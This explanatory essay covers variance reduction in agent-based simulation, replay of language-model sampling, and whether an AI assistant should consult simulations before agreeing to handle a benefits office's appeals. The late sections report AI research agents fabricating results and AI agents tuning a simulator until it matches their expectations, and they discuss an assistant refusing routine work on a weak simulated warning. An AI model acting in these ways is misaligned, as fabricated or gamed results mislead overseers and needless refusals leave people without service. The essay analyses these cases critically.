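Most of the noise has nothing to do with the office in question. For example, a caseworker resigns in another county, or a court approves an AI decision in March rather than June. If modellers gave both runs the same accidents, a technique called common random numbers, the accidents would cancel out in the subtraction. For two runs with equal variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, the variance of the difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*), so the number of pairs needed is 245,000 × (1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.999 reduces it to 245 pairs.

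A program takes its random numbers from a generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. Giving two runs the same seed usually fails to give them the same chance events, as Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most agent-based models of disease use one list for everything, so as soon as one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number can go to a different purpose.

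In the appeals model, suppose an office that delegates also needs a random contract length, and the next random numbers on the list are 0.80 and 0.45. The second office has a 50% chance of delegating, so it delegates if its number is below 0.50. If the first office delegates, the program uses 0.80 for its contract length, and the second office gets 0.45 and delegates. If the first office does not delegate, no contract length is needed, so the second office gets 0.80 and does not delegate. The second office's decision changes even though its chance of delegating is the same, and later offices also get different numbers in the two runs.

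*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes a placebo test for whether runs that share a seed stay in step. The simulation includes a vaccine that does nothing, but the program still draws a random number to check whether it worked. If that extra draw changes the course of the epidemic, the runs are out of step. Passing the test doesn't prove that they are aligned. When they aren't, their results may even be negatively correlated, and then sharing a seed makes the comparison noisier than using unrelated runs.

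### Tying each draw to an event

Klein and colleagues solved the problem by giving each kind of decision its own list of random numbers. At every time step the program moves each list forward by a fixed amount, and each agent reads the number at its own fixed position. If one office doesn't use its number for contract length, no other office uses it instead. Agents born during the run get a position through their parents, and a meeting between two agents uses a number calculated from both of theirs.

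Buffalo and colleagues go further and do away with the list. Their program calculates each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "office 412, decision to delegate, March 2028". The same seed and label give the same number in every run, whatever happened earlier, and the program never calculates numbers for events that don't occur. Speed is not a major obstacle. One generator of this type is about 5% faster than a common standard generator, and another takes twice as long as the standard one.

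The modeller has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees one health worker in the first run and a different one in the second. If the label for a random draw names the appointment, the patient gets the same draw in both runs, whereas if it names the patient and the worker, the draw changes with the worker. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on whether the model already includes everything about a worker that affects the risk. A label must not contain anything that the delegation could alter. If it included the number of offices that have delegated so far, one extra delegation would change every later draw, and the runs would again differ by chance.

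Buffalo and colleagues report no simulation tests. Klein and colleagues tested their method in three health models, comparing it with runs that share a seed but use a single list. The table shows how many times fewer runs their method needed for the same precision.

| Model | What differs between the two runs | Reduction in runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Births and deaths among 100,000 people who don't infect each other | A treatment for severe bleeding reaches 10% of mothers | 38-fold |
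| The same | It reaches 90% of mothers | 3-fold |
| A six-month epidemic, up to 10,000 people | A vaccine reaches 5% of people | Over 10-fold |
| The same | It reaches 90% of people | About 20% fewer runs |
| HIV, starting with 10,000 people | Five more years of a circumcision programme, measured after 5 years | 24-fold |
| The same | Measured after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| The same | Measured after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

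The first and third models count maternal deaths and HIV infections averted. In all of the models, the method helps most when the intervention affects few people, so it should suit a study of one office in 10,000. But the gain fades as the consequences spread, as they do when the appeals offices lose their caseworkers over ten years.

A correlation of 0.999 would mean a 1,000-fold gain if runs that merely share a seed were uncorrelated. Klein and colleagues exceeded that gain on one outcome, the number of births in the model without infection, but the treatment affects births only indirectly. In the HIV model, where people affect each other, the gain peaked at 125-fold about three years after the intervention began. The appeals question would still need about 2,000 pairs with a 125-fold gain, and more than 100,000 with a 2.3-fold gain.

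Correlations measured in economic simulations are also below 0.999. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated 100 households and a government that learns its own tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Each version ran with the same 22 seeds. The correlation between paired runs ranged from 0.917 to 0.993 for GDP and from 0.681 to 0.963 for wealth inequality, depending on the government's aim.

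| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed to detect 0.00016 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 245,000 |
| 0.681 (the lowest in Sharma's tests) | 78,000 |
| 0.993 (the highest in Sharma's tests) | 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 245 |

Pairing the runs made Sharma's estimate much more precise. When the government aimed for both a high GDP and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.052 to a fall of 0.027 with paired runs, and from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018 when the analysis treated them as unrelated. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government to one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income leaves it in the same one. If so, pairing works well as long as the intervention doesn't push the economy into another regime, as a tipping point would.

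### When the two runs really part

Even with perfectly aligned random draws, two paired runs will differ widely if the delegation tips 6,000 offices in one of them. In the example, the difference between paired runs is 0.0001 in 9,999 of every 10,000 pairs and 0.6001 in the remaining one, so its variance is about 0.0001 × 0.6² = 0.000036. With a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, that is 45 times the variance at a correlation of 0.999. The correlation therefore can't be higher than about 0.955, and the modeller needs 11,000 pairs instead of 245.

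On average, 11,000 pairs would contain only about one tip. A third of the time they would contain none, and the modeller would conclude that a delegation never affects anyone else. With 245 pairs, there would be no tips 98% of the time. Estimating the chance of a tip with a standard error of a fifth of its value takes about 25 tips, and so about 250,000 pairs. Common random numbers therefore make an otherwise infeasible estimate easy if the effect consists of many small influences, but they help much less if it comes from a rare cascade.

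Rather than wait for tips to occur, a modeller could start runs from states where the number of delegations has stalled just below the level that triggers one. The modeller would then have to weight each result by how often such a state would arise, which again depends on thresholds nobody can observe.

### Replaying a language model's random choices

Language models also make random choices. A model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program usually turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent procedure, in which the program adds a random number from a particular distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. All the randomness is then in the added numbers, which a modeller can store, or calculate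 from labels, and reuse in another run.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to see how a text would have differed if the model had been altered first. In one test, they edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then reused the random draws behind sentences that had nothing to do with museums. The texts still differed by 10% to 15%, even though this was one of the most precise edits they tried. After a broader edit, the same draws changed a man's birthday from 28 to 24 October and his job from financial regulator to politician. The model chooses each token based on the text before it, so small differences add up quickly.

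In a simulation of the appeals offices, the model would stay the same but the prompt would change, so that an office manager might read that 35 other offices have delegated instead of 34. If the reply then gains one extra word near the beginning, the random numbers meant for the tenth token apply to a different part of the sentence. They therefore drift out of alignment within the reply, even though event labels prevent this in the rest of the program.

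The modeller can avoid this by asking the model only for the probability that the office delegates, as GPT-4o gave probabilities for the households in the consumer confidence simulation. The program then compares that probability with a labelled random number. If the 35th delegation raises the probability from 40.0% to 40.1%, only one office in a thousand changes its decision. However, the offices can no longer argue with each other or circulate unclear memos, which was one of the reasons for using a language model.

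Replaying the same random draws also requires the model to give the same scores to the same prompt, which often doesn't happen on servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model that always took the most probable token. The model produced 80 different texts. All were identical for 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles several requests at once, and the number depends on how busy it is. That number affects the order in which the chips add up figures, which changes the rounding. With the company's modified software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

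The software fix that makes runs exactly repeatable was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing exact repeatability could cut the speed of everything processed alongside it by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a different method that is 15% to 324% faster than the software fix, so the slowdown is shrinking. But only whoever runs the server can apply either method, so a researcher who rents access to a closed model depends on the company to offer it. Without it, always taking the most probable token only delays the point at which repeated runs diverge. In one test in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), runs typically first differed at token 56 with this setting, compared with token 5 at the default.

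A perfectly repeatable model can still produce very different results after a trivial change to its input. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of language models that discussed 12 scenarios on a system with no randomness. Rewording or reformatting a scenario without changing its meaning often changed the committee's final decision. Decisions were often more stable when the members judged separately. Common random numbers can't remove this instability, because it comes from the prompt and not from random draws. Replacing "34" with "35" could have as much effect as one of those rewordings, for reasons unrelated to offices copying each other.

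If a modeller can align the events around the model but not the model's own choices, pairing removes only part of the noise. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives the formula for AI agents in training that face the same tool failures but choose their words independently. If the shared events explain a share *λ* of the variance, a paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with 1/(1 − *λ*) times as many runs. At 90%, pairing cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of ten. To cut it from 245,000 to 245, the shared events would have to explain 99.9% of the variance, so what the simulated people say could explain almost none of it.

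### Errors that more runs leave in place

With unlimited computing, a modeller could eliminate the noise and know exactly what the model implies, but the model may still be wrong about the world. Subtracting one run from the other removes some of the errors that both runs share, such as the wrong guess about retirement ages, but not all of them.

An error about how strongly offices follow each other doesn't cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, even though both use the same wrong value, because the difference between the runs comes from offices following each other. As with the two players who responded to each other, the total effect of one delegation is 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the number of further delegations that each one directly causes. The 1.6 offices correspond to a *b* of 0.375. The error in the difference grows near a tipping point. If *b* is really 0.90 but the model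 uses 0.95, one delegation results in 20 delegations in total in the simulation and 10 in reality.

A small error in the level can also ruin the comparison when there is a trigger. If the trigger is 2,401 delegations and the model stalls at 2,400, one more office sets off 6,000 others. If the real country stalls at 2,350, one more office sets off none. The model's level is wrong by half a percentage point, well within what a ministry planning its training budget could accept, but its answer to the assistant's question is 6,001 delegations when the correct answer is 1.

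A simulation can get the level exactly right and still get the sign of the difference wrong. The two invented groups, for instance, cooperated equally often but reacted to an example in opposite ways.

Errors in how the simulation models the offices' reactions to each other therefore remain in the comparison, and those reactions are all the modeller wants to learn about when studying a single delegation.

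### A rule shared by many copies

The number of runs depends on the square of the effect, so a larger intervention is much easier to study. Many offices may use copies of the same assistant, and copies that receive similar requests will often respond alike. Almost all of the GPT commuters, for example, chose the same road. Instead of changing one office's delegation, a modeller can change the rule by which all the copies decide, for example "accept routine appeals" compared with "accept them only if the office keeps training caseworkers". If the effects of the separate delegations add up, the numbers look like this:

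| Offices that decide alike | Effect on the share that delegates | Runs per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00016 | 245,000 |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 25 |

For 100 offices, 25 runs are enough to show that the rule matters. Again, the modeller already knows part of the answer, because the 100 offices' own delegations make up 0.01 of the 0.016. Detecting the other 0.006 takes about 174 runs per arm, and more if it comes from a rare cascade. If each run has a 1% chance of a cascade, 25 runs would include none 78% of the time. Hundreds or even thousands of runs are possible with a rule-based model, though millions usually aren't. More runs don't remove model error, but the real effect of a rule is also large enough to observe. A ministry could allow the assistant in some counties and not in others, then compare the counties with the simulation.

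Simulating offices one at a time can also miss effects that depend on how many delegate. Suppose 6,000 other offices will follow once 50 of the 100 have delegated. If the other 99 of the 100 all accept or all refuse, one office's choice changes nothing for anybody else, because the threshold of 50 is met or missed whatever it chooses. A modeller who simulated the offices one at a time would find an effect of one office each time, for a total of 100. Simulating the rule would show the true effect of 6,100.

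The objection is that an AI instance, one running copy of the model, controls only its own act. The other copies have no information about its refusal, so they go on as before. If each of the 100 instances attributed all 6,000 offices to its own decision, the same offices would be counted 100 times. An instance might then refuse a request to prevent a cascade, leaving this office's claimants waiting for months without preventing it.

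Decision theorists disagree about cases of this kind. On the causal view, a choice should be judged by what it brings about, so the instance should consider only one office. Others reply that identical copies with the same instructions and the same request are in effect making one decision, and that each should choose the answer it would want all of them to give. This reply is strongest when the copies are identical, but in practice the requests differ in wording, the companies update their models, and earlier experiments found that changing only the layout of a prompt can change behaviour a lot. An instance therefore can't be sure whether 99 others will give the same answer or only nine.

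The disagreement matters less when the effects of separate acts add together. An instance then weighs 1.6 delegations against the benefit to one office, and evaluating the rule means weighing 160 delegations against the benefit to 100 offices, which is the same comparison. A modeller can therefore simulate the rule and divide by 100 to get the average effect of one act. Where there is a trigger, dividing gives 61 offices per act in the example above, although no single act has that effect.

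The objection also doesn't apply to the company that makes the assistant. The company writes the instructions for all the copies, so it can choose the rule, and simulating the rule's effects can inform that choice. But its control is limited, because an office that is refused may buy a competitor's AI. If 80 of the 100 offices did so, the company's rule would determine only 20 delegations. The effect on the share would fall from 0.016 to 0.0032, and the number of runs needed to detect it would rise from 25 to about 610 per arm.

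## Could an AI consult a simulation while it handles a task?

Suppose the short-staffed benefits office asks the assistant in the morning to start on its routine appeals that afternoon. Before agreeing, the assistant could write and run its own model, call a simulator that other people maintain, or look up a result that somebody calculated earlier. It could also follow a rule that its developer wrote with the help of simulations. All four options are technically possible, but they leave very different amounts of time for finding mistakes.

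### Writing a model on the spot

AI systems can already turn a plain description into a working simulation within minutes. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where a researcher types in a scenario and AI agents convert it into a standard specification, then a graph of who does what to whom, and finally code. Three experts rated the code for 50 scenarios at about 4.2 out of 5. Most errors were logical, such as a variable without a starting value.

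That rating is good for a draft that a researcher will read, but a small error can matter a great deal if nobody reads it. In the example of 100 offices with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on, delegation stops at one office. If the program's running count started at 1 instead of 0, it would reach 2 after the first office delegated, and all 100 offices would end up delegating. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends treating all model-written code as a first draft and walking through it after every revision. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) describes fully automatic model building as promising but still at the prototype stage or limited to specific uses. Guo, Zhao and colleagues find in *From Script to Stage* that doubts about reliability and rigour also hold back social experiments designed by AI.

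The platform built by Wang and colleagues had its best result with a game in which players pay into a common pot. In the simulation, followers contributed mainly in response to what their leader contributed. When 120 people then played the game, their results across conditions correlated with the simulated ones at 0.915. This is encouraging because a delegation forecast also has to compare conditions. But a correlation doesn't show that the simulated effects were the right size, and the researchers could check this result only because people can play the game in a laboratory.

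Some AI systems already run simulations in the middle of a task. *MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) describes an AI that writes social science papers and can call a simulation as a tool, alongside web and literature searches. The paper calls the simulated output "first-hand" data. On a test of report quality, the system scored 48.2 overall, compared with 50.0 for Gemini Deep Research, but it scored higher on insight (52.2 compared with 46.8). A simulation could raise a report's scores without being right about how people behave.

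### Looking one step ahead

An AI can also run a much smaller simulation during an ordinary conversation. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called "Foresee and Act". The AI drafts an action, such as a reply. A language model then predicts the next state of the conversation, including what the other party will think of the reply and how they may respond. The AI uses that prediction to revise its draft.

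The researchers tested this on 100 conversations in which two AI agents with private goals interacted, for example by negotiating. A separate evaluator scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent under test reached its goal. Looking ahead improved most combinations of agent and predictor, by up to 18%, but some stayed the same or got worse. A model's skill as a player was a poor guide to its skill as a predictor. GPT-4.1 played much better than Llama 4 (6.04 compared with 4.52), but the two were almost equally useful as predictors (6.34 and 6.36). In another comparison, the gain was larger when the two parties were competing than when they were cooperating.

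The evaluator scored only whether the agent achieved its goal. The method would help the appeals assistant word a reply that the office manager accepts. But it predicts one person's reaction to one reply, while the structural question concerns 10,000 offices over ten years, or 120 monthly steps.

Zhou and colleagues stopped at one step to limit the cost and the build-up of errors. They warn that over more steps the predicted states may drift away from reality, and that the agent may adapt to quirks of the simulated conversation. If each monthly step had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 120 steps of a ten-year forecast would be right only 0.2% of the time. A forecast of an overall share can be more reliable than this suggests, because many small errors can cancel out. But an early error can grow where offices copy each other, and a successful one-step test doesn't show whether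 errors will cancel out or grow.

### Calling a simulator that already exists

Simulators that an AI can operate already exist. AgentSociety 2, a successor to the city simulator, can be controlled by typed commands or over the web, according to its documentation. Its package page also lists support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. Wang and colleagues offer their simulator as an online service, which has over 100 registered users.

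SocioVerse2, the platform that Zhang and colleagues used for their Chicago and economic simulations, offers two services through the same protocol. The population service has ten functions and draws simulated people from five collections. These hold about 10.4 million searchable profiles, 97% of them based on real users of X and the Chinese platform RedNote. If no collection contains an attribute that a study needs, the service can generate it and label it as synthetic. The event service covers 21 sources of economic data, news and surveys. It returns only what had been published by a given month, so a simulation of March can't use April's figures.

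These services would help the appeals assistant less than their size suggests. The profiles describe individuals, but the model has to represent offices, each with a staff, a backlog and a training budget. A researcher can upload a list of offices, but somebody would have to compile it first. The event sources are mostly American and don't record how many public offices have handed their appeals to AI. SocioVerse2's forecasts of official indices were also barely more accurate than repeating the last figure.

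To help compare runs, the platform can copy a finished run up to a chosen month by replaying every recorded action, then continue it with and without an intervention. Zhang and colleagues attribute any later difference between the two branches to the intervention alone. This claim is too strong when a language model makes the decisions, because its random choices may also differ after the split.

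SocioVerse2 also requires the researcher to confirm the expected cost before every run that uses a language model. If the assistant called the service during the task, someone would have to give that approval, and the person available would be the office manager who wants the delegation.

### Looking up a result or following a rule

In the third arrangement, researchers simulate many types of delegation beforehand and store the results. Engineers commonly use a related technique. They train a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, on many runs of a slow simulation, and it then predicts the result of a new run without performing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* reports such surrogates for fluid mechanics, among other uses. None of the social simulators described here comes with stored results for delegations.

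A rule-based model could fill such a table in a reasonable time. Six properties of a delegation, such as the size of the office and whether it keeps training staff, with three values each, give 729 types. Running the model 25 times with the delegation and 25 times without it for each type makes 36,450 runs, which would take about 20 hours at two seconds each. The assistant could then quickly find the right row, and experts could examine the whole table before anybody used it. But the assistant would still have to know which row applies, and the table can't cover a type of delegation that nobody thought of.

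In the last arrangement, only the developer runs the simulation, and could use it to compare "accept routine appeals" with "accept them only if the office keeps training caseworkers" and put the better rule into the assistant's instructions. This allows months rather than minutes for the simulation, and the effect of a rule shared by many copies is much easier to detect than that of one delegation. Testing an AI in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one is an established idea. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) does this with an AI that sets policy during an outbreak, because testing it on a real population isn't yet feasible. *Multi-Agent Social Simulation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes language-model simulations as a low-risk step before experiments on real people.

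### What a run costs

If 10,000 agents each make ten decisions a day, and every decision takes one request to a language model, a simulated year takes 36.5 million requests. Wang and colleagues report that one round with 100,000 agents took about 3,538 seconds. At that rate, the simulated year would take 15 days. More computers would shorten this, but each agent has to make its 3,650 decisions in order, so at one second per decision the simulation would take at least an hour on any amount of hardware.

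In October 2026, the news article *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026) reported a simulation of 12 million households over 24 months that took less than four hours. The November version of the primary paper, *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a much simpler calculation. Each household chose twice whether to put off a large purchase or to finance half or all of it, once with a purchase goal and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. An accounting program then calculated the following 12 months of spending, cash and debt from each choice. The households made 24 million choices in total, which is less than a year's worth for the 10,000 busy agents, and they did not influence one another.

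The run was still fast, at 1,672 choices a second on 14 graphics processors. It used a small model with 421 million parameters that picks from a list of options and writes no text. The table applies that speed to simulations of the appeals offices, although a model that reads long letters and writes replies would be far slower.

| Design, for one simulated year | Model requests | Time at 1,672 requests a second |
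| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 model-driven offices, ten decisions a day | 36.5 million | 6 hours |
| 300 model-driven offices, ten decisions a day, and 9,700 that follow written rules | 1.1 million | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 model-driven offices, one decision a month | 120,000 | 72 seconds |
| Stored probabilities for 100 types of office in 15 situations | 1,500, for any number of runs | 1 second |
| Written rules only | 0 | Not applicable |

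An office doesn't decide several times a day whether to delegate its appeals, so the monthly design may lose little. Large simulations save requests in similar ways. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the million-agent platform OASIS doesn't use a model for every action or keep all its agents active all the time.

The fourth design follows *Indirect tipping* (2026), which studies how conventions spread among AI agents. Because its agents remember at most three events, the researchers could read the model's probabilities for every possible memory once, store them, and let the simulated agents draw from the stored values. An office that remembers only whether each of the last three offices it heard about delegated has 15 possible memories, counting shorter and empty ones. A simulated office of this kind can't respond to anything else, such as a court ruling or a persuasive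 letter.

All these figures must be multiplied by the number of runs. Comparing two rules for 100 offices needed 50 runs in the simplest case, or about 13 days with the first design. Detecting the effect of one office's delegation needed 490,000 runs, or about 340 years. With written rules or stored probabilities, ordinary computing can handle that many runs, and time and expense are no longer the main obstacle.

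### What the assistant doesn't know

An instance sees one conversation. The office manager can say how many caseworkers the office has and whether it intends to keep training them, but a simulation needs much more:

- how many similar offices are delegating now, including those that use a competitor's AI
- which offices take notice of which others, and how many delegations each is waiting for
- how quickly caseworkers lose the skill to decide appeals, and how long retraining takes
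- how often copies of the assistant make the same mistake on the same file
- what the ministry would do if the AI failed
- whether this office would delegate anyway if the assistant declined.

The developer could supply part of the first item by counting similar requests, if its privacy rules allow. Testing the assistant on old case files would supply the fourth. The others require research on real offices, and the assistant has to guess at them until somebody does that research.

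A simulation's result can depend on a guess about how long skills last after an office delegates. In the unbroken row of 100 offices, the share that could still decide appeals without AI after five years is 52% if skills last 12 months, 64% if they last 24, and 88% if they last 48. A minister might find 88% acceptable and the other two figures alarming, and the assistant's conversation with the office manager would not help it choose among them.

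Zhou and colleagues found in a small sample that a poor description of the situation can cause more errors than poor reasoning. They examined 64 wrong answers to questions about what characters in a story believe. The AI had misdescribed the situation in about 80% of them, and only 8% were pure errors of reasoning. The stories at least contained the necessary information, but the assistant's conversation with the office doesn't.

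### Results that mislead

An AI may report results that it made up or got from faulty code. Zhang and colleagues cite recent audits in which AI research agents fabricated results and departed from their announced plans. Made-up results are easier to catch if a separate program runs the simulation and keeps a record, and SocioVerse2 stores the output of every stage for this reason. If the code is faulty, the recorded numbers will still be wrong, so somebody has to check the code too.

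Automatic checking can introduce its own bias. In *Eco3S* (2026), AI agents write a simulator, run it and compare the output with the behaviour they expect from the design. If the two differ, the agents change the settings or prompts and run it again. This is sensible for checking that the number of offices stays at 10,000. But if the agents expect delegation to spread slowly and the simulation produces a sudden cascade, the same procedure could remove a result that the office ought to know about.

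The person who wants the delegation may also supply the simulation's assumptions. An office manager could sincerely assume that other offices decide independently, so that one delegation leads to no others. But if each delegation causes 0.9 further ones, ten offices end up delegating instead of one. Assumptions in the question can easily shape the result, as the platform of Wang and colleagues shows. They gave it no established theory, and it reproduced a classic result by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which neighbours become more alike while the population stays divided into distinct cultures. But the research question already stated that people interact more with neighbours who resemble them, which is the mechanism behind Axelrod's result.

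Language models also react to claims in their prompts. Li and colleagues gave simulated households a note with statistics about what happened after a tax cut. The note changed 57 of one model's 128 spending choices and 38 of another's. One protection is to run the simulation twice, once with the office's assumptions and once with defaults fixed in advance, and to report both results. The office's account still deserves weight on matters the office knows best, such as its staffing plans.

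Blind spots are harder to remove when one model plays all the people, or when copies of it also check the result. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents working together on code, job applications and reviews of scientific papers. As the agents exchanged views, their scores moved closer together. In the coding task, the exchange reduced the overall rate of security flaws but made certain flaws more common. Neither new random draws nor a mixture of models from different families solved the problem. The agents were not simulating people, but a simulation of office managers built on similar models could easily have the same weakness.

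Asking one copy of the assistant to imagine what the others will do is also risky, because the warned GPT commuters badly misjudged what their own copies would do. Running the actual copies on the same files avoids the need to guess.

People can also trust a precise number more than they should. In a smaller trial of Li and colleagues' purchase experiment, average spending rose by 17,148 yuan when the inputs were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. The 95% intervals, 14,819 to 19,601 and 639 to 1,825, did not overlap. They accounted for which households were sampled but not for the choice of language. In the large run, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase under both limits. Li and colleagues say this age pattern needs checking against real demand before anyone uses it for forecasts.

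In the same paper, a model that forecast well gave an odd prediction about a simulated tax cut. It had predicted the yearly spending of 1,060 Chinese households with the lowest average error of any method tested, 2% lower than the error from assuming that households would keep spending as before. The researchers then simulated a tax cut worth 221 yuan per household over the last months of the year. The model predicted that households would spend 904 yuan less, about four times what they had gained, while a smaller version predicted that they would spend 503 yuan more. An assistant that relied on the most accurate forecaster would have got an implausible estimate of the tax cut's effect. Reporting several models' results would have revealed the disagreement but would not have shown which model, if any, was right.

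### Who should rely on a simulation, and when

One position is that an AI should treat a simulation as one input when it judges each case. Its supporters can point out that an assistant without a simulation still relies on a vaguer picture of what other offices will do. The assumptions in a written model are explicit, so someone can object to the 24 months. The model can also include facts that a general rule ignores, such as an office serving as the training centre for its whole county. However, nobody has time to check the model during the task, and the AI instance handling it lacks most of the inputs.

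Another position is that the developer should use simulation only to set rules in advance. The developer can then try several models, invite criticism and compare a rule's effects across counties. Offices in the same situation also get the same answer, whereas a model written anew for each request might use 12 months for one office and 48 for the next. But a rule is coarse and slow to change. It treats the county's training centre the same as an office whose last caseworker is about to retire, and a mistake in it affects every office that uses the assistant.

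The strictest position is that simulations should get no weight until somebody has validated them. Ye and colleagues come close to it by demanding robustness audits, though a simulation could pass an audit and still not match the real world. If validation means comparing the forecast with what happened, the appeals forecast can't be validated until the ten years it was meant to warn about have passed. Supporters can answer that parts of the model are testable much sooner, such as how quickly offices copy each other, and that an AI can act on other evidence meanwhile. For example, the higher margins at German petrol stations are a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any simulation.

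These positions also differ in what happens when the simulation is wrong, either because it predicts a harm that wouldn't occur (a false alarm) or because it fails to predict one that would (a missed harm).

| Use of simulation | After a false alarm | After a missed harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In each case | An office may lose a useful service. If many copies use the same simulator, they repeat the error elsewhere. | The assistant helps, and the reassuring result may keep it from asking about training. |
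| For rules only | Every office under the rule bears the cost until the developer changes it. | The harm can spread to every office under the rule, but comparing counties may reveal it. |
| No weight until validated | The simulation causes no cost. | Harms that only the simulation would have revealed go ahead. |

None of these uses is best on both counts. Readers who think structural harms are common and hard to reverse will worry most about the last column, while those thinking of claimants who wait four months for a decision will worry more about the middle one.

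### A question, a warning or a refusal

The strength of evidence an assistant needs from a simulation depends on how it uses the result. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 types of delegation would cause serious structural harm, and that a simulation flags 80% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones. It would flag 8 harmful types and 198 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the flagged types would be harmful. These numbers are invented and probably overstate how well a simulation would perform.

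If the assistant refused every flagged request, it would turn away 198 harmless types of delegation for every 8 harmful ones. Even if refusing always prevented the harm, the harm would have to be about 26 times as great as the loss from a refusal to justify refusing on average. Refusing often won't prevent the harm, because the office can buy another company's AI.

The assistant could ask whether two caseworkers will keep deciding some routine appeals by hand, and offer to set the work up that way. Asking takes a minute or two, so the office loses very little if the simulation's warning was false. If the warning was right, asking may preserve the skill that the simulation showed disappearing. A result with a 4% chance of being right can therefore justify asking, though not refusing the task. The case for refusing is stronger if the harm is very large and hard to reverse, if several independent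 kinds of evidence agree, and if refusing would actually stop the harm.

*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly recommends that policymakers use simulations to explore possibilities and not rely on them for predictions. A thoughtful assistant could ask about training without a simulation, since the worry follows from ordinary reasoning about how people learn a job. The simulation adds something only if it prompts a question that nobody would otherwise have asked. For example, it might show that the number of offices that delegate matters less than whether neighbouring offices do so in the same year, because then none of them can lend the others a caseworker.

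Warnings need more care than questions. An office that reads "our simulation predicts that your county will lose its caseworkers" may mistake a guess for a finding. A fairer warning would state its most important assumption, for example that staff lose the skill within two years, and say that nobody has measured it. People also learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong. If thousands of offices receive the same warning, it can change what they do, as it did for the AI commuters.
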